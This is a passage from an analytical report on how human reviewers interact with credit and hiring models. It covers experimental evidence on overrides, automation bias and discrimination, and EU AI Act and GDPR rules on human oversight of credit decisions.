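p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.18 for a borrower with a 10% chance of default and 0.48 for one with a 40% chance, so riskier borrowers will usually count as more complex. Jansen and colleagues therefore included each loan's predicted chance of default in the analysis. The gap still grew with complexity, but not with the predicted chance of default. This is reasonably good evidence that something other than risk made the underwriters worse.

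Incentives could still explain this. Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate, in which case underwriters may have understood them well. She suggests checking whether the clustering below 125% is greater among complex loans, and whether underwriters beat the algorithm at maximising their own pay, which would mean they were good analysts pursuing the wrong goal.

The answer affects what an employer should do. If the problem is pay, the employer can change it, as the Chinese lender did when it added default rates to its officers' evaluations. A better bonus won't help somebody who can't weigh forty facts at once, but a model's advice might. However, if reviewers still earn a fee for each contract and can override the model, the fee can still influence their decisions.

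### When evaluators disagreed with an algorithm

In the field experiment in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help, a combination the car lender didn't test. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. According to the journal editors' summary in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the joint decisions were better than those of people alone or the algorithm alone in all four conditions, although the size of the gain varied.

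Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The evaluators improved on it by finding some of its few mistakes. They benefited most from noticing "algorithm self-contradiction", when the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent with each other.

Suppose an algorithm recommends rejecting a shopkeeper's loan application and highlights three facts: she has repaid every earlier loan on time, her debts are low for her income, and she recently changed her telephone number. The first two are reasons to approve the loan. Even if the evaluator has no information beyond what the algorithm used, he can see that the highlighted facts don't support the recommendation and that he should examine the case closely. He would have had no such warning if the algorithm had highlighted two missed payments and heavy debts.

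Showing the rationale didn't make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their disagreements more selective. Evaluators have to disagree with the algorithm sometimes for the combination to outperform it, but too much disagreement makes the combination do worse. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. One evaluator overrides it 40 times, correcting 28 mistakes and reversing 12 correct decisions, which leaves 34 errors. Another overrides it 150 times, correcting 35 mistakes but reversing 115 correct decisions, which leaves 130 errors.

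Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but didn't add value. This weakens the popular argument that a person helps by bringing a different perspective. For example, an evaluator who distrusts anyone under 25 has a different perspective from a model that ignores age, but he will overrule the model and reject many young people who would have repaid.

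Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest another reason why people override at the wrong times. In three experiments on predicting demand, also summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people tended to take a fixed weighted average of their prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew anything useful. Suppose a model recommends a $100,000 credit limit and the supplier's credit manager would choose $60,000. If she always splits the difference, she sets the limit at $80,000. That is too high if she has heard that the buyer lost its largest customer, and probably too low if she has heard nothing. Telling people which facts the algorithm had already considered reduced the problem, because they could then see whether their knowledge was new.

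ASU News introduces the loan experiment as a case for pushing back against AI, but Lu's own explanation is narrower. He says that too much disagreement made decisions worse, and that the useful skill was noticing inconsistency. He says combining people with AI reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals, but the interview doesn't explain how the researchers knew which rejected applicants would have repaid.

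### More information and explanations

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment at an Asian microloan company. Some evaluators saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and home ownership. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, mobile phone use and how often the applicant visited shopping centres or hospitals. *Better together*, an article in W. P. Carey News, published by Lu's business school, gives the default rates.

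| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, before the company used AI | Existing process | 12.8% |
| People alone | Large | 10.6% |
| AI alone | Large | 5.2% |
| People with AI and its explanations | Large | 3.1% |

The combination beat both people and AI alone, as complementarity requires. But a default rate can also fall because a lender rejects more applicants, and the article gives no approval rates. Lu and Zhang also report that prediction accuracy improved, which makes it less likely that the evaluators were simply stricter.

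According to the abstract, decisions improved significantly when evaluators had both large amounts of information and explanations. The results suggest that each can also help without the other. When evaluators had only the 12 basic facts, adding AI with explanations cut the default rate by 2.5 percentage points compared with people alone. The larger set of facts also seems to have helped people who had no AI.

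Extra information and AI with explanations appear to have worked better together. If people with 12 facts had the company's earlier default rate of 12.8%, extra information alone lowered it by 2.2 points and AI with explanations alone lowered it by 2.5. Adding these effects would give a default rate of 8.1%, but the actual rate with both was 3.1%. The explanations may not be the reason, because the AI also had more data in the large condition. Its advice was probably better, so evaluators could have gained a lot by following it. Isolating the effect of the explanations would require comparing evaluators who saw the same advice with and without them.

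*The Power of Disagreement* gives another reason to doubt the stronger claim, since people and the algorithm together did better than either alone, even with limited information and no rationale. However, the two papers share two authors and have nearly identical designs, so they may draw on the same experiment. Until other researchers repeat it, the papers should probably count as one piece of evidence. The fraud analysts described earlier did no better with explanations, so the benefit of explanations may depend on the task or on what they contain.

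Lu and Zhang also recommend leaving borderline cases, where the score is close to the cut-off, to the machine, although many systems refer these to people. They would have people re-examine what they call "random" cases, in which the facts form no consistent pattern. An applicant with an excellent repayment record but very erratic spending might be one. If the model were quite confident about such an applicant, a rule based on closeness to the cut-off would never send the case to a person. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's research page, people corrected the machine by connecting newly available facts with overlooked ones.

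### A banker's final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied how a person can affect both a decision and what happens after it. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts. It was right about 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen.

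Twenty-seven experienced bankers then each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. They recommended whether to invest, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, and made a final recommendation. They had the same seven facts as the AI and never spoke to the borrowers. They earned €10 if a randomly chosen recommendation was correct.

The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say didn't compromise the advice. This is a little too generous, because with so few bankers, the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. The bankers overrode the AI in 30% of cases. A 3-point loss means that for every 100 recommendations, they corrected about 13 or 14 of the AI's mistakes and replaced about 16 or 17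 of its right answers with wrong ones.

In the second part of the study, customers received money to invest and made initial choices among ten of the loans. They then received advice that the researchers randomly labelled as coming from AI, from a banker working with AI, or from a banker. Customers given either banker label got the same advice, the bankers' most common final recommendation. The AI's advice and the bankers' were each right on seven of the ten loans. They disagreed on two, so each must have been right on one of them.

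Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had worked on it, especially for riskier loans, and they earned more as a result. Knowing that the banker had used AI made little difference, which suggests they weren't acting on a belief that people and AI make a better team. In a further online experiment, emotional trust in the adviser appeared to explain the effect.

The bankers therefore made customers more willing to follow the advice without making it more accurate. This helped customers because the advice was better than their own first choices, but the same trust would have made bad advice more harmful. A supplier might likewise accept a lower insured limit more readily if an underwriter had signed the decision. The supplier would be happier, but the insurer shouldn't take the supplier's confidence as evidence that the underwriter had improved the limit.

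### Why the combinations differed

The banker result fits the pooled results of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but did better where people were the stronger partner. The microloan results are unusual because people alone had twice the AI's default rate, yet still improved on the AI's results when they worked with it. One such exception is compatible with an average from 106 experiments, so a bank with a very accurate model should still expect its staff to perform like the German bankers until it has evidence that they do better.

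What people know seems to explain some of the difference. The German bankers had no information that the AI lacked. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions in some cases and background information about the patient in others. The predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but the background information did.

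Kesavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops. When staff could adjust the forecasts used by the stock-ordering algorithm, profits rose by an average of 4.92%. According to the editors' summary, the benefit was greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. A product with little sales history resembles an opaque borrower, because the algorithm has few records to learn from and an experienced employee may know why it will sell.

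### Complex cases and opaque borrowers

The rule "send complex cases to experts" usually treats two kinds of difficulty as one. Suppose a credit insurer is asked to cover sales to two buyers. One is a distributor with ten years of accounts, debts in three currencies, a pending lawsuit and payment records from 40 suppliers. The other is a two-year-old private company with no published accounts and two suppliers. The distributor is complex, while the young company is opaque. If a model's predictions are equally uncertain for both, a system that refers cases by uncertainty will send them to the same underwriter.

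The complexity measure in the car-loan experiment has this problem too. It records how hard a default is to predict, which can be because the file is hard to interpret or because it is nearly empty. The decline in human performance is therefore evidence against sending people hard cases in general. It is weaker evidence about opaque borrowers whom a person can investigate, because the underwriters mostly worked from applications that dealers sent them.

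Other evidence shows more clearly that people did better at supplying information the model lacked than at weighing information it already had. The loan officers Liu studied missed combinations of recorded facts. The suppliers Costello and colleagues studied helped most with private buyers that had no social media presence, and the officers Chen and colleagues studied seemed to add most when an interview revealed something missing from the records.

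Suppose an insurer refers 100 complex and 100 opaque buyers to its underwriters, and its model is wrong about 20 in each group. The underwriters can call the opaque buyers and their suppliers, and they correct 10 of the model's mistakes but change 4 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. They have no new information about the complex buyers, and they correct 5 mistakes but change 8 right answers to wrong ones.

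| | Errors on complex buyers | Errors on opaque buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Review both groups | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Review complex buyers only | 23 | 20 | 43 |
| Review opaque buyers only | 20 | 14 | 34 |

Following the usual rule literally, by reviewing every uncertain case, gives the worst result. Total errors fall from 40 to 37, but results on the complex files get worse. An insurer that tracked only its overall error rate would miss this and might refer even more of those files for review.

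The microloan experiment is the main evidence for sending complex cases to people. Its evaluators did best when given about 70 facts, which makes a complex file. But the AI had already weighed those facts and showed its reasons, so the evaluators could look for inconsistencies instead of starting from scratch. This supports a narrower rule that experts should check the model's reasoning on complex cases without taking them over. The car lender's underwriters took over completely and did worst on the hardest loans.

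The distinction also helps decide who should handle borderline cases. Near the cut-off, the expected profit from approving a buyer is close to zero, so weighing the same facts again gains little. New information is most useful there, because even a small piece of news can change the decision. Lu and Zhang's advice to leave borderline cases to the machine therefore makes sense for evaluators who work only from the file, but would be a mistake for a supplier who can phone the buyer.

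A buyer's opacity isn't a sufficient reason on its own to refer a case to an underwriter. If she can't contact the buyer or anyone who has dealt with it, she'll be guessing from the same thin file as the model. An insurer could find out how often this happens by having underwriters record any facts they learn about each referred case that weren't already in the file. If they rarely learn anything about a certain kind of buyer, the insurer could stop referring those cases and give underwriters more time to call people about the others.

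## Bank staff overseeing a biased model

Lenders also rely on reviewers to stop a model from discriminating against customers. A reviewer can fail by accepting unfair advice from the model or by overruling fair advice out of prejudice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both failures in an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (HR). *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account.

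### How the experiment worked

The researchers first needed applicants whose behaviour they could measure, so in February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in the two countries complete two tasks. For the hiring task, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average. For the lending task, they played a trust game in which each person decided what to do with a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, that an investment would turn into 300 points. They could repay anything from nothing to the full 300, and on average repaid 108.

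Gaudeul and colleagues then trained two models for each task to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" model used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that they first tried software that corrects for bias. They removed gender and nationality because the software didn't work well enough for both at once.

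Removing them lowered the lending model's measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%. Both figures are less impressive given that a model that always output "no" would be 70% accurate. The "fair" model may still be unfair. If women in the sample earned less than men, a model that rewards high income would tend to give women lower grades.

That summer, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from the fair model and a third had advice from the generic model. Everyone saw all six facts about each applicant, including gender and nationality. Those with a model also saw its grade for each fact and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had repaid more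 or solved more sums.

### How often participants followed the advice

Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. The table compares their average results with the results of always following the model.

| | Banking: points repaid per 100 lent | Hiring: correct sums |
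|---|---|---|
| People alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| People with the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Always following the fair model | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| People with the generic model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Always following the generic model | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The models didn't improve people's choices, and people working alone did no better than chance. But the potential gains from following the models may be exaggerated, because the models scored the same 528 people whose results they were trained on.

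The experiment can't distinguish distrust of the model from lack of interest in the task. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low rate at which participants followed the advice to algorithm aversion. But someone who clicked through the pairs without much thought would also ignore about half of the advice, and participants earned only about €4 to €6 from their choices. They weren't purely guessing, though, since their choices reflected the applicants' characteristics and their own stated preferences.

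HR staff reported relying on the models more than bankers did, and rated them as fairer, more accurate and easier to understand. The gaps were about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Reported reliance is poor evidence of behaviour, because people who said they relied on the model were no more likely to follow it.

The professions also differed when they worked alone. Bankers showed no detectable preference by gender or nationality, and they considered income, which HR staff did not. The biases found among people working alone therefore seem to come mainly from the hiring half of the experiment. The main estimates of how the models changed those biases combine both professions, so they are a weaker guide to bankers than the total of 1,411 participants suggests.

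### Results for gender and nationality

People working alone chose women more often than men with similar characteristics. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model. The generic model gave men much higher grades, and its users moved towards choosing men.

The two accounts differ on how far participants' preferences shifted. According to the conference paper, the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. Gaudeul and colleagues say the same in the summary of their full report, but elsewhere in it they write that the generic model reduced discrimination by offsetting the earlier preference for women. A breakdown by participants' gender may explain this difference. Men went from favouring women to favouring men, while the effect on women was weaker, so the overall result may have been close to equal treatment.

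The generic model also gave Germans higher grades, and people who used it chose Italians less often. German participants were less likely to choose Italians when they worked alone, and the fair model, which ignored nationality, didn't correct this bias.

Italian participants showed no national bias when working alone but became biased against Italians when they used the generic model. This is hard to reconcile with the conference paper's conclusion that people followed the generic model more when it matched their own preferences. The full report is also inconsistent on this point, since it later describes the model as influencing Germans more.

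Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair model could help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman's work would score 7 and a man's 6, and a manager hires a woman only if she is at least 2 points better. With an accurate model, he always hires the man. Without one, he might misjudge their scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. They found no sign of this effect. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

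### One pair of applicants

This result fits the simple idea that a reviewer's preferences and the model's advice add together. Suppose two loan applicants are alike except that one is German with an adequate interview score and the other is Italian with a very good one. The fair model recommends the Italian because of the interview, while the generic model gives nationality more weight and recommends the German.

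Suppose also that any recommendation moves a reviewer's opinion half a point towards the recommended applicant. One reviewer gives the Italian 1 point for the better interview but the German 2 points for being German. Another gives the Italian 0.3 points for the interview and ignores nationality. The table shows whom each would choose and by what margin.

| | Alone | With the fair model | With the generic model |
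|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who prefers Germans | German, by 1 | German, by 0.5 | German, by 1.5 |
| Reviewer with no national preference | Italian, by 0.3 | Italian, by 0.8 | German, by 0.2 |

The first reviewer overrules the fair model and accepts the generic one's advice, but chooses the same applicant every time. If the bank looked only at override rates, it might accuse him of algorithm aversion in one case and automation bias in the other, when the problem is his prejudice. The second reviewer isn't prejudiced, but the generic model leads her to make a discriminatory choice. To tell these problems apart, the bank needs to know whom each reviewer would have chosen without advice.

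### Company interests and guidance

The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. These volunteers were happy to use AI to process data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least willing to trust it with soft information such as an applicant's performance in an interview.

When fairness and their employer's interests conflicted, participants put the employer first. A German finance employee asked whose perspective he should take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

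These attitudes could make staff reluctant to challenge a biased model that appears profitable. But in the experiment, participants didn't follow the generic model more often, even though following it was more profitable. The experiment also had only thirteen volunteers, so it can't show how common such attitudes are among bank staff.

A bank could still use this willingness to follow company policy. It could tell reviewers to override a model when they learn something relevant that isn't in the file, such as a new contract, and to write down what they learned. It could also forbid overrides based on gender or nationality, which a prejudiced reviewer would be free to make if told only to use their judgement.

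### What carries over to real credit decisions

The trust game leaves out most of what makes lending difficult. People in the game chose how much to repay, whereas real borrowers often default because they run out of money. The game had no credit histories, collateral or interest rates. Participants also had to choose one applicant from each pair, but a loan officer can approve both or neither.

With 528 people and no separate test sample, the advantage the models gave men and Germans could partly reflect chance. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that these groups are better credit risks or that real lending models favour them.

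Participants were told more about the model's bias than most real reviewers would be. This should have made the generic model easier to resist, so its influence on them is worrying. But users of the two models rated them equally fair, so many may not have absorbed the warning.

The experiment still suggests that having a person review a credit decision doesn't show that it is fair, and that removing a characteristic from a model doesn't keep it out of the decision if the reviewer can still see it. The effect sizes and the 55% follow rate depend too much on this artificial task to apply to a bank.

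Lenders should therefore test final decisions as well as the model's recommendations. Suppose a model recommends approving 50% of both German and Italian applicants with similar records, but after review the bank approves 52% of the Germans and 44% of the Italians. An audit of the model alone would miss this gap, because the reviewers created it. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly defines effective oversight by its positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

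In trade credit, national bias would be harder to detect because a buyer's country can affect its risk of non-payment. An insurer could account for country risk, then compare overrides for foreign and domestic buyers with the same score. Any remaining difference might reflect real knowledge about the buyers, but the insurer would know which cases to examine.

### Better models and less effort

A reviewer with no prejudice may still miss a model's mistakes because checking takes effort. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a more accurate model can make this worse. In a simplified version of his argument, a right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, checking costs C and always reveals the right answer, and the model is right with probability P. The reviewer gains from checking only if

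1 − C > P

If C is 0.2, a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. A reviewer will check the advice of a model that is 75% accurate, and every final decision will be right. If the model is 85% accurate, she will accept its advice without checking, so 15% of her decisions will be wrong.

She is better off because she now gets 0.85 per case instead of 0.80. The bank is worse off only if mistakes cost it enough to justify the checking she has stopped doing. In that case, it could pay a bigger bonus for accuracy. If this reduced the relative cost of checking to 0.1, she would check the 85% model too. But if she were right only 80% of the time when she checked, the bank should want her to accept the better model's answers.

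Dell'Acqua tested the idea in hiring rather than lending. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for mathematical ability only. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with a model that was 75%, 85% or nearly 100% accurate, and he told them how accurate it was.

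The table covers the last 32 applications, after the practice rounds. The times and accuracy rates for recruiters with a model come from adding his estimated effects to the averages for those without one.

| Model | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Recruiter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Nearly 100% accurate | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

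Recruiters with the 85% model spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% model, a clear difference, although they opened about as many sections. The evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5), and the larger gap on a measure that also counted their confidence was only borderline significant.

Recruiters with the 85% model were also about 10 points less accurate than the model itself, so they would have done better by accepting all its advice. The reported averages imply that, for every 100 applications, they corrected about 8 of the model's 15 mistakes but changed about 18 of its 85 right answers to wrong ones. Recruiters with the 75% model corrected about 24 of its 25 mistakes and changed about 23 right answers to wrong ones, so their review made almost no difference to overall accuracy.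 The figure of 24 is surprisingly high. The weaker model's mistakes may have been obvious, or its accuracy on these applications may not have been exactly 75%.

These results support Dell'Acqua's broader point that a company should test people and the model together before deciding how to combine them. They are not a reason to buy a worse model, because the 85% model alone would have beaten recruiters using either imperfect model.

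The Commission's experiment is only partly comparable. Its generic model was more accurate than its fair one, and participants followed both equally often, but the researchers had told them about the models' biases, not their accuracy. The fraud analysts described earlier also worked faster with a model's score, but their accuracy fell in one experiment and rose in the other, so spending less time on a case doesn't always lead to a worse decision.

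### Remedies for inattentive review

A bank can plant test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations among credit applications, as it can among sanctions alerts. The design of the test matters, because a simple check may catch people who aren't reading at all but miss those who have become less careful. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, 19 of the 181 recruiters failed a simple attention check, but the failures were spread evenly across the groups, even though the groups spent very different amounts of time on their work.

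A bank also needs to plant many cases. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 wrong recommendations, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Combining results for a whole team would give a more useful estimate.

A bank could look for bias by planting pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name or nationality. Dell'Acqua cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan that used nearly identical CVs and found that employers were more likely to reject applicants with African-American-sounding names. This is good evidence that matched files can reveal discrimination, but not that planting them makes reviewers fairer or more attentive.

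Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. In the example above, this would show that the first reviewer had always preferred the German applicant and that the generic model had changed the second reviewer's mind. It would also let the bank measure correction and false-override rates.

There is less evidence that giving a judgement before seeing the AI's advice improves decisions. In studies of bankers by Yang and colleagues and of doctors by Campagner and colleagues, all participants did this, with mixed results. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show whether judging first helped. Judging first certainly can't remove a prejudice that the reviewer already has.

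Hiding irrelevant characteristics is a more direct way to deal with prejudice. Dell'Acqua cites a study of orchestras by Goldin and Rouse in which auditions behind a screen led to less biased decisions. A bank could hide an applicant's gender and nationality from a reviewer who works only from the file, unless the law or the credit decision requires them. This wouldn't work for a loan officer who interviews the applicant.

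The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring, guidance on overrides, and giving staff data on their performance and possible biases. These proposals drew on the interviews and workshops, and the experiment didn't test them.

Staff need to see enough cases to learn from feedback on their overrides. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were told whether they were right after each of eight practice applications with the model. The 85% accurate model would make only about one mistake in eight applications on average, which is too few for recruiters to learn when to distrust it. All the groups received feedback, so the experiment couldn't measure how much it helped.

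Banks can give feedback most easily in document checking, where a senior examiner can settle a disputed discrepancy the same day. In lending, where outcomes arrive late or not at all, the bank can at least ask reviewers to explain their overrides. But if only overrides require an explanation, accepting the model's recommendation becomes the easier choice, even when it is biased. Asking reviewers to also explain a random sample of the recommendations they accepted would reduce this incentive.

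## What law and supervisors ask of human reviewers

European law requires human oversight of some credit models and lets people demand human intervention in some automated decisions about them, though human review doesn't guarantee a fair decision. Both rules protect individuals, so they don't cover most of trade finance, where customers are usually companies.

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model has both sets of duties.

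Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable these people to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output in any particular case, decide not to use the system, or stop it safely.

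A person doesn't have to check every decision. A lender could let a model decide routine applications as long as somebody monitors it and can step in. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

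Neither article sets a minimum correction rate or a maximum false-override rate. Article 14 requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and a reviewer who is aware of the bias can still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing this bias. The provider can add a warning to the screen, but reviewers' caseloads and bonus criteria, which the bank sets, probably matter more.

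These duties do not apply to credit scoring yet because the EU postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 in an amending law known as the Omnibus. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for systems such as credit assessment to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus also clarified the scope of the Act's grace period for systems already on the market by the relevant date. Private companies using such systems have to comply only if the design later changes significantly, so an old credit model could stay outside the rules for years.

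### Which credit models are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) or to establish their credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) explain how the Commission reads this point, though even final guidelines wouldn't bind the courts.

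A model can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The draft gives the example of a score that supports a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which includes scoring how likely someone is to repay. A lender therefore can't avoid the duties by describing its score as advice.

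Point 5(b) has an exception for detecting financial fraud. Under the draft, it covers only systems whose main purpose is fraud detection, such as a tool that looks for forged bank statements. Such a tool stays outside point 5(b) even if the lender later uses its output in a credit assessment. Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the exception, but they are outside point 5(b) anyway unless they also evaluate creditworthiness.

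The draft also excludes systems that only set prices, value collateral or monitor credit risk internally after a loan is made, but it covers a system that both evaluates borrowers and sets their interest rates.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for this right: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person. Refusing someone credit meets the third condition.

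A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from an agency and having an employee sign the refusal. The agency could then claim that it had only calculated a number, and the lender that a person had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency disclosed only its general method.

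The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". The Court reasoned that Article 22 could be circumvented if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply.

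Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person doesn't have to invoke it. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A credit agency usually has no contract with the applicant, so it may find the contract exception harder to use than a lender would. According to Michalsons, the Court left it to the German court to decide whether a national exemption covered SCHUFA's scoring.

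The Court gave no percentage at which a lender begins to draw strongly on a score, and one is hard to derive from refusal rates because careful review and no review can produce similar rates. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 1,000 sole traders and is wrong about 50 of them. A perfect reviewer would approve those 50 and refuse the other 950, while a reviewer who never opened a file would refuse all 1,000. Their refusal rates, 95% and 100%, could both count as "almost all cases".

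A lender could lower its refusal rate by telling staff to overrule the score more often, but this would make a perfect reviewer's decisions worse. A better way to show that a person really decides would be to record what the reviewer looked at, what they learned and why they agreed or disagreed with the score.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities explained what counts as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. The review must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Together with the AI Act's requirements, these criteria give a fairly practical test of human involvement.

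Authority means the reviewer can change the outcome without unreasonable difficulty. Many of the suppliers in the slider experiment gave their credit staff little or none before they had the slider. That was lawful, since their buyers were businesses and no law required a review, but a lender couldn't call the same arrangement meaningful review of a decision about an individual.

The reviewer also needs the facts behind the score, some idea of where the model tends to fail, and a way to obtain missing information. Someone who sees only "42 out of 100, reject" has no basis for disagreeing. Having enough time is just as important. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to notice a misread figure but not to telephone an applicant.

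When someone contests a decision, the reviewer has to consider what that person says. Human intervention can improve accuracy most at this point, because the applicant may supply soft information or correct a mistake in the file. If a sole trader's record includes the debts of another person with the same name, running the model again on that record will repeat the error.

A reviewer who meets all these conditions can still be prejudiced or simply wrong.

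### Applying the rules to three cases

Suppose a self-employed carpenter in Munich is waiting for a customer to pay a €20,000 invoice. A finance company would give her €16,000 now and the rest, less its fee, once the customer pays. The finance company uses a model to decide whether to accept her.

The carpenter is a natural person even though she needs the money for her business. If the model scores her ability to repay, it probably falls under point 5(b), and Articles 14 and 26 will apply from December 2027 unless the grace period covers the model. The wording of point 5(b) makes no exception for people in business. The Commission's draft justifies the point by access to essential services and treats loans and credit in general as essential, but some doubt remains because its main examples are consumer loans and mortgages.

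Invoice finance often depends more on the customer who owes the money. If the model scores only that company, it isn't evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness, so point 5(b) shouldn't apply. The carpenter may still be able to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if software refuses her application without meaningful human involvement, because Article 22 depends on how the decision affects her, not on whose credit the model scored. A separate tool that checks whether her invoice is forged would come under the fraud exception.

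In the letter of credit for the Indonesian shoes, software checks one company's documents for a bank that has promised to pay on another company's behalf. The software doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness or make decisions about individuals, so neither point 5(b) nor Article 22 applies. UCP 600 requires the bank to examine the documents but doesn't require a person to do it. If the software wrongly refuses them, the bank has broken its promise whether or not an examiner approved the refusal. Sanctions law also holds the bank responsible for missed matches, no matter how it divides the screening between people and software.

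The AI Act's oversight duties also don't apply to a credit insurer that automatically sets a limit on a corporate buyer, because the buyer isn't a natural person and Annex III's insurance entry covers only life and health insurance. Data about a company is generally not personal data, so the GDPR's Article 22 doesn't apply either. This could change for a very small buyer if the insurer's model scores the owner's personal credit history, because the insurer would then be evaluating a natural person.

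| | Invoice finance for a sole trader | Letter of credit between companies | Insurer's limit on a corporate buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Probably, from December 2027, if the model scores the trader | No | No |
| Duty to tell the person about a high-risk system | Same as above | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if software effectively decides and the effect is significant | No | No |
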